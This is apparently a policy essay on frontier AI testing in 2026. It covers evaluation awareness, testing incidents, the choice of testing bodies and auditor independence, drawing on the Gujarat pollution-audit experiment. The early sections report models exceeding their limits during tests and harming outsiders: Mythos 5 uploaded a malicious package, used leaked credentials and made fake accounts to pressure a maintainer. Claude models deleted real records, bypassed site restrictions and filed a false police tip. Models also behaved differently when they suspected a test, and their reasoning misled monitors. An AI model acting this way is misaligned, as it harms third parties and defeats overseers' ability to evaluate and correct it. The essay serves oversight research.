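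The 96% figure measures suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic has tried to measure that effect more directly by examining activity inside its models during the company's own automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its reviewers judged that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company has published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. This is a good objection, because two models could get the same score even if suspecting a test made one more careful and the other more reckless. The first would be more dangerous than its results suggest, and the second might be less dangerous.

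Recklessness of this kind did appear in 2026, when Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a test environment and kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Clearer signs that the system was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. UK AISI's researchers found something similar in their own simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

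A developer whose model misbehaves in a test may say that the model knew the scenario wasn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right, because a model that justifies misbehaviour by assuming it is in a simulation can make the same assumption in a real hospital's network. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since that suspicion may be why it behaved well.

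Evaluators can partly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can build tests from records of ordinary use, so that fewer details reveal the test. They can also run one task in several versions, some with more obvious signs of a test than others, and report how far the behaviour shifts. If it hardly shifts, a high level of suspicion matters less. Anthropic trains Claude for this consistency, and under its written principles Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences might be real. Training a model merely to stop mentioning its suspicions would be worse than doing nothing, because evaluators would lose the evidence and the suspicion might remain.

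Monitoring after release can catch some of what a test misses, but it is getting harder too. UK AISI tracks the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving, such as how informative its written reasoning is. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Anthropic, for example, tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled them as well. But monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

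### Tests that do harm themselves

To measure a dangerous ability, testers remove the safeguards and tell the model to attack something. If the model can reach the outside world, the test becomes a hazard. This happened several times in 2026.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but were not told which systems were in bounds.

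According to the September report, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real, but it carried on in most reruns. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January but came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, and no sign that the models had coordinated with one another or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

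UK AISI, by contrast, had given the models internet access on purpose, so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found that in ten of them a model had acted against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten came from Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)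 reports no real-world harm.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reviewed how it designs them. It could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now has live monitors that can block a model's actions, and sets conditions that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. Any testing rule should impose similar conditions on testers, including government ones. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, and isolation is a much better understood problem than alignment.

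But a model tested without internet access lacks tools that a real attacker has, so its score may understate the danger. An obviously sealed environment also gives the model one more clue that it is being tested. A convincing replica of part of the internet would reduce both problems, at some expense. Testers could also allow the model a short list of outside sites and have a person or a program approve anything it tries to send to them.

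The hazard also arises outside tests of hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described milder cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

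Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known of these cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing after Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models and was about nine months old at the time, so a testing rule limited to frontier models would probably not have applied to it.

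## Choosing who does the testing

Testing frontier models requires scarce specialists, a lot of computing power, secure premises and a developer that hands over its model. Five kinds of organisation could do this testing: a government institute, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under a government supervisor, a regulator with its own power to block releases, a group of competing private verifiers, or an industry body without government oversight. As of December 2026, only the government institutes are operating, and the other four are still proposals.

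### A government institute

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name. The terms of these agreements can change with the administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives by the time it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

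UK AISI also tests by agreement, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without the institute testing it. The institute is close to ministers. Its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

An institute's main attraction is that it can start work without a new law. Its staff can get security clearances, it has nothing to sell, and it can test models with public weights without anyone's permission. NIST lists CAISI evaluations of several Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

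CAISI is short of money, however. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and estimates that even a limited version of the office would need $26 million a year. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee in the summer but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

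CAISI has also had an unsettled year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its test results. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July, so any such order either was temporary or did not cover them.

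OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would strengthen CAISI, write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then override the states' own versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bigger budget would let CAISI run better tests, but developers could still withhold a model from it unless Congress also gave the office a right to see it.

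### A self-regulatory organisation under supervision

Most proposals for an SRO start from FINRA, which every American brokerage firm has to join to trade securities. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

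FINRA writes the rules for its members' conduct, subject to the SEC's approval. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite of a rule goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

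Hassabis would adapt this model to a standards body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would pay most of the cost, since the body would have to attract world-class specialists and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. The tests would cover cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. They would also check that an AI model writes out its reasoning in text people can read.

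The 30-day review would stay voluntary until the protocol was shown to work. Developers would help write the first tests, and the body would switch to its own unseen tests once it had the technical staff. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what would bind a developer that refused, or who would judge when the protocol was good enough to become compulsory. A developer facing a difficult test would have strong reason to argue that the protocol wasn't ready.

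Google, which owns DeepMind, had published a similar plan in June and called the body a FARO. According to Bloomberg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version, which was under White House review in July and would have the body report to the SEC. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because although it knows how to oversee an SRO, it lacks the technical knowledge and security arrangements to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats.

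Thomas has worked out the institutional details more fully than the companies have, and has proposed two designs. In April he wanted the government to recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing group of developers, as the SRO. Each member would have had a seat on the board and paid fees. In July he proposed that the members elect the industry governors together, so that no company would own a seat. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer. CAISI's testing staff would form the core of a new supervising agency.

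That agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this power is necessary because an SRO left alone would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. The SRO's examiners, working separately from the people who design the tests, would follow a model from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models for purely internal use would also have to pass safety evaluations. This requirement is an advantage over a review that begins 30 days before release, because it could have covered the kind of research model that escaped from OpenAI in July. The developers' own safety officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on an evaluation, and could lose it if they signed carelessly.

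The main argument for an SRO is that people who understand the technology write rules that bind every competitor. Rivals also have a reason to want each other examined. Thomas adds that even the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants, so a direct regulator would probably depend on the industry's knowledge anyway.

FINRA is an imperfect precedent, though. It mostly examines how thousands of firms treat customers and keep records, under rules developed over decades. An AI body would test unreleased products from perhaps a dozen companies, using methods that evaluators still disagree about. The obvious worry is that these companies would capture the body. Thomas accepts that with so few members, each would have great influence, but expects the small number to make them easier to watch. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger would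 depend on how willing the supervisor was to intervene.

### A regulator that can block releases

Amodei would have a government regulator make the final decision on releases. His example is the FAA, which has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later. A similar regulator for AI could stop a release itself, without waiting for an industry board.

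*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a related design in which a federal regulator sets the safety standards with advice from industry, government analysts and independent researchers. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them. If a threat emerged that the standards did not cover, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. The ban on lowering standards protects them from lobbying, but it could also preserve a requirement that turns out to be useless, which is a serious drawback when nobody is sure yet which tests work.

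The best argument for a regulator of this kind is that it would replace an improvised system. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating over its models without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). With a regulator, developers would know in advance which tests they had to pass, and everyone would know whom to blame for a bad decision.

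A regulator would still have to find people who can judge the models. The FAA relies on manufacturers' own engineers for many of its checks, an arrangement that drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator with too few specialists would be tempted to rely on developers' staff in the same way.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding, higher pay and faster rulemaking, but he objects that it has never done so. This slightly overstates the case, because Congress has granted some of these advantages separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the SEC pays above the ordinary civil-service scale. But no federal agency pays its engineers what an AI company does, and Thomas is probably right that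 Congress would not grant all of these advantages to one agency.

### Competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set goals and private firms would do the testing. In Thomas's account, an expert group organised by the government would set mandatory standards and license the auditors, and a developer would need an auditor's approval to deploy a model. The standards would specify outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the auditors would compete to find better or cheaper ways of checking that models meet them.

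A related proposal for private governance makes certification optional and rewards it. A developer joins a government-authorised private body, which checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. The government could authorise many such bodies, each with its own methods and costs. If a body lost its authorisation after a member's safety failure, all its members would lose their protection. California's SB 813, a bill pending in April, would similarly have a state commission license verifiers that could grant legal benefits.

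Competition among testers has an advantage when nobody knows the best way to test a model, because several testers can try different methods, while a single tester may keep using a poor one for years. A second tester might also notice what the first missed, but only if someone pays for both to examine the same model.

The weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier, so verifiers competing for customers may find that a lenient test attracts more of them than a good one. The government can guard against this by checking the verifiers' work, but Thomas points out that the expert group would have to run its own tests to know whether an auditor's results are valid, duplicating the work it had meant to delegate. It could check only a sample, as many other inspectors do, but with a handful of new frontier models a year, a useful sample might include most of them.

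The collective penalty is also weaker when a body has few members. Thomas notes that the private-governance plan allows for small, specialised bodies, whose members face little pressure from peers. Peer pressure would be similarly weak among frontier developers. If a dozen developers split among four bodies, each body would have about three members, and a verifier that offended one member could lose a third of its customers.

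### An industry body without government oversight

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, as *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also noted. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before the government became more involved.

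OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

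The Standards Authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. In September, its founders were still debating whether it should run tests itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to those resources, but they had not settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. They also had not set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

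The Standards Authority's great advantage is that it needs no vote in Congress. It also has a respectable precedent in the self-regulatory body that the American nuclear industry created, without a government supervisor, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also watches nuclear plants closely and can shut them down. The Standards Authority would have no such regulator behind it, so a member that disliked a finding could ignore it or leave. Companies that agree on common rules without legal authorisation also risk antitrust suits, which Congress could prevent by exempting a self-regulatory organisation.

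The accord that President Trump and the leading companies signed on 29 September has some similar provisions. Each company promised to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed, so they seem to object less to audits than to a new regulator. The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the body that would certify auditors may not exist by then.

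Thomas suggests a way to give an industry body some official standing without waiting for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the resulting test guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. A company with no interest in federal contracts could still stay out.

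### The five forms compared

The table assumes that each form works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Form | Pay and expertise | Classified threat information | Speed | Legitimacy | Reach over non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Government pay, few staff | Direct access | Quick to change tests, but cannot make binding rules | Public body, exposed to politics | Any model with public weights; others by agreement |
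| Supervised SRO | Market pay | Through cleared staff or a government partner | Weeks or months to change a rule | Public process, industry money | Foreign models through American hosts and deployers |
| Regulator that can block | Better than an institute, below market | Direct access | Slow to change a rule | Clear legal authority | Everyone the law covers |
| Competing verifiers | Market pay, staff spread thinly | Each verifier needs clearance | Quick to change methods | Depends on the licensing authority | Wide if certification is compulsory, otherwise none |
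| Industry body alone | Market pay | No settled arrangement | Quick if members agree | Weakest | None |

Thomas puts the going rate for a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's entire funding would pay for 15 people and leave nothing for computing. If a supervised SRO raised $100 million a year from a dozen members, each would owe a little over $8 million, a small amount for companies whose models cost billions to train. Money alone would not solve the problem, because few people can do this work. The Standards Authority's possible science advisers, for instance, included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes, the head of METR. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for public service, like those that intelligence agencies use, so that evaluation becomes a career of its own. Their proposal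 is sensible, but it would take years to produce experienced testers.

The need for access to secrets is a reason to have the government do the testing. Testers who know what foreign hackers are trying to do can design more realistic tasks, and a test may reveal a method of attack that nobody should publish. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. A body that sees every developer's unreleased models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community help the testers improve their tests, but not write them. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get a confidential report, and only the details of dangerous abilities would be classified. Competing verifiers fit this arrangement badly, because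 secrets could leak from each additional firm with access.

A tester can change a test more quickly if the test isn't legally binding. A government institute can write a new cyber task whenever it likes because the task has no legal force. But once a developer must pass the task to sell its model, changing the task is a legal act that the developer may challenge. In April Thomas wanted an SRO to be able to update its benchmarks immediately, with the supervisor free to suspend the change afterwards. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules. That is safer constitutionally, but it could slow Hassabis's quarterly updates if the law counted a new benchmark as a new rule.

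Testing bodies that the industry runs or pays for have the most difficulty establishing legitimacy. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Open-source developers fear that they will have little part in writing the standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They also think the public will distrust a tester that measures only the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs and privacy. They propose that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, industry pay for shared testing equipment, and organisations with a record of public service run the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the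 Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights.

A government-run tester starts with an advantage here. In a survey that Thomas cites, 80% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed. But this support is for government rules in general and might not survive a partisan fight over a particular model.

The forms differ most in how they treat developers that never joined. The Standards Authority would not initially assess Meta or many open-source developers, although its standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Thomas would bar foreign developers from joining a supervised SRO, because Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules and foreign nationals could not get the clearances for sensitive tests, but their models would still have to meet its rules. An American cloud company could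 offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version.

Open-weight models are harder, because the foreign developer has no reason to cooperate. Thomas would put the burden on the American company that deploys the model. The supervisor would test popular open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company could deploy only a registered model and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous by further training. Like Hassabis's rule for the American market, the register would not cover people who run the weights privately. Any of the other forms could use such a register if Congress made it binding.

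Google's June paper favours reciprocity as the long-run arrangement, under which each country tests its own developers' models and recognises the others' approvals. Governments would first have to trust one another's testers. The closest arrangement so far is the cooperation between CAISI and UK AISI, and nothing similar exists with China.

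## Keeping the tester independent

A tester is independent if it would lose nothing by reporting that a model is dangerous. Few outside testers of frontier models meet that standard. The developer may pay them, choose them, control what they see, hire their staff and supply much of their expertise, and any of these can make them more lenient, even without a bribe. Regulators of pollution, credit ratings, aircraft and brokers have faced the same problem, and in one case researchers measured how well a remedy worked.

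### How a tester comes to depend on a developer

Payment is the most familiar way for a tester to lose its independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and so may depend financially on the companies they assess. If the developer also chooses the tester, a tester known for strictness can lose contracts. The accord of September 2026 between the White House and the leading companies does little to prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and might gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these points open, so a developer could hire the firm that helped design the safety controls under review.

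A company can pressure a tester by controlling access to its models, even if it doesn't pay the tester. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A tester that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

An evaluator may also depend on a company in a subtler way, by hoping to work there next year at a much higher salary. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders and job moves among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such links show a conflict of interest, but they don't by themselves show that anyone softened a report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman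 (2026) objects that the employment check in the Forum's standard for independent evaluations misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

Testers also rely on developers' knowledge, since the people who built a model usually know best how to get good results from it. An evaluator who learns the subject from a developer's engineers may come to share their view of which risks matter.

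All these pressures grow when there are few firms to test. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) observes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. If every member paid the same fee, FINRA would lose about 0.03% of its budget by expelling one brokerage, while a regulator of a dozen AI developers would lose about 8% by expelling one of them.

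### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on remedies comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Even so, some auditors evidently skipped measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

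Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a reformed system, which ran for two years from 2009, and left the others to hire auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

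- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

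Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at plants in the ordinary system, which let the researchers compare the two groups. The table shows the results for all pollutants together and for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
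| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while the engineering colleges found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

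The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their discharges into water. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants had reason to respond because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them.

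Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another and that re-checks alone, for example, would do little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and neither plants nor officials have any say, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network.

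Re-checks might work even better for AI in one respect, because a developer can store a model and a second tester can run the same test on exactly the same version, whereas a factory's emissions can change within days. A re-check would reveal a tester who skipped the work or misreported a score, but not a poorly chosen test, because both testers would get the same misleading result. An accuracy bonus has the same limit, since there is no settled measure of a model's danger to compare the verdict with.

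The other difficulty is the small number of releases and testers. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings faced roughly an 89% chance that a re-check would cover at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10, if the choices are independent). At the same re-check rate, a tester who slanted one verdict on one model would face a 20% chance. With only a few frontier releases a year, a regulator should re-check part of the work on every one. Random assignment is also less useful with three or four qualified testers than with the 42 audit firms that worked in Gujarat in the first year.

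### Credit ratings, Boeing and FINRA

Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest analogy to developers paying their own evaluators. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate the bond's risk, a model that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In a second study, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than colleagues who dealt with the business side. An agreement with New York's attorney general in 2008 made issuers pay for ratings up front, and Congress later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. Issuers could still choose their agency after both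 changes.

Aviation shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts. After the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had known of problems and not told the agency. Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over whom manufacturers appoint to do this work. Keeping delegation was probably unavoidable, because the FAA could not have replaced so many engineers. An AI tester that uses developers' staff to run its tests would need staff of its own who can repeat them.

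FINRA's history is one of growing federal control. The law of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for many more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, as the Cato Institute recounts. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983.

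Critics still call FINRA lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, believes some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than compliance. SLCG, a consultancy that works for securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labeled no firm "restricted" in the first year it had that power, though by SLCG's analysis at least 13 deserved the label. Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which those governors' interests change and the board's priorities change with them. Requiring a majority of outsiders on the board is useful, but the rule is weak if nobody checks the organization's work.

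### Six rules and three proposals

These cases suggest six rules for an independent tester.

1. Someone other than the developer assigns the tester and decides what the test will cover.
2. Developers pay into a common pool, in amounts fixed before testing begins and for several years at a time.
3. The tester has a right to see every covered model, including models in internal use, so that a developer cannot punish a bad report by refusing access.
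4. A second tester repeats part of the work, without warning, and publishes any disagreement.
5. Evaluators disclose past jobs, shareholdings and job offers, and wait for a fixed period before they join a developer they have judged.
6. The tester controls the wording of its report and says what it examined and what it left out.

Current definitions of independence cover only some of this. The VET AI Act, a Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, calls for separate ownership and proof of financial independence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators who work inside a company. It would bar evaluation organisations that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one, and it forbids payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for full editorial control and several evaluators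 per company. These are good minimum conditions, but a tester could meet all the financial ones and still worry about its next contract.

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, fund them from industry fees and assign them to developers. This would satisfy the first rule and much of the second. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad report has a reason to stay out. Making audits compulsory doesn't fully solve this, since about 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit in 2009. Congress could encourage participation by making it a condition of federal contracts. The Federation also wants to support new auditing firms, without which there would be few to assign at random.

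Nguyen and colleagues have a better proposal for access. They would put multiyear funding and access to models, including undeployed internal ones, into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat their work as a route to a job at a developer. Still, an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so a statutory right of access would be stronger.

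The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest, but its conditions are more about the scope of the work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says a badly designed system could ignore the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. An independent auditor is of little use if the audit covers only a harmless question. CDT (2025) had advised that the degree of independence should suit the purpose, and that auditors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. On that view, a developer looking for bugs can hire anyone, and the six rules matter when the public or a regulator will rely on the result.

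Some developers accept part of this. Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for a lenient evaluator, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

### Independence from government

A tester with no ties to industry may still depend on politicians. The government buys AI models, sets security policy for them and sometimes quarrels with the companies that make them.

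The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how serious such a quarrel can become. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting court rulings. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear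 the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

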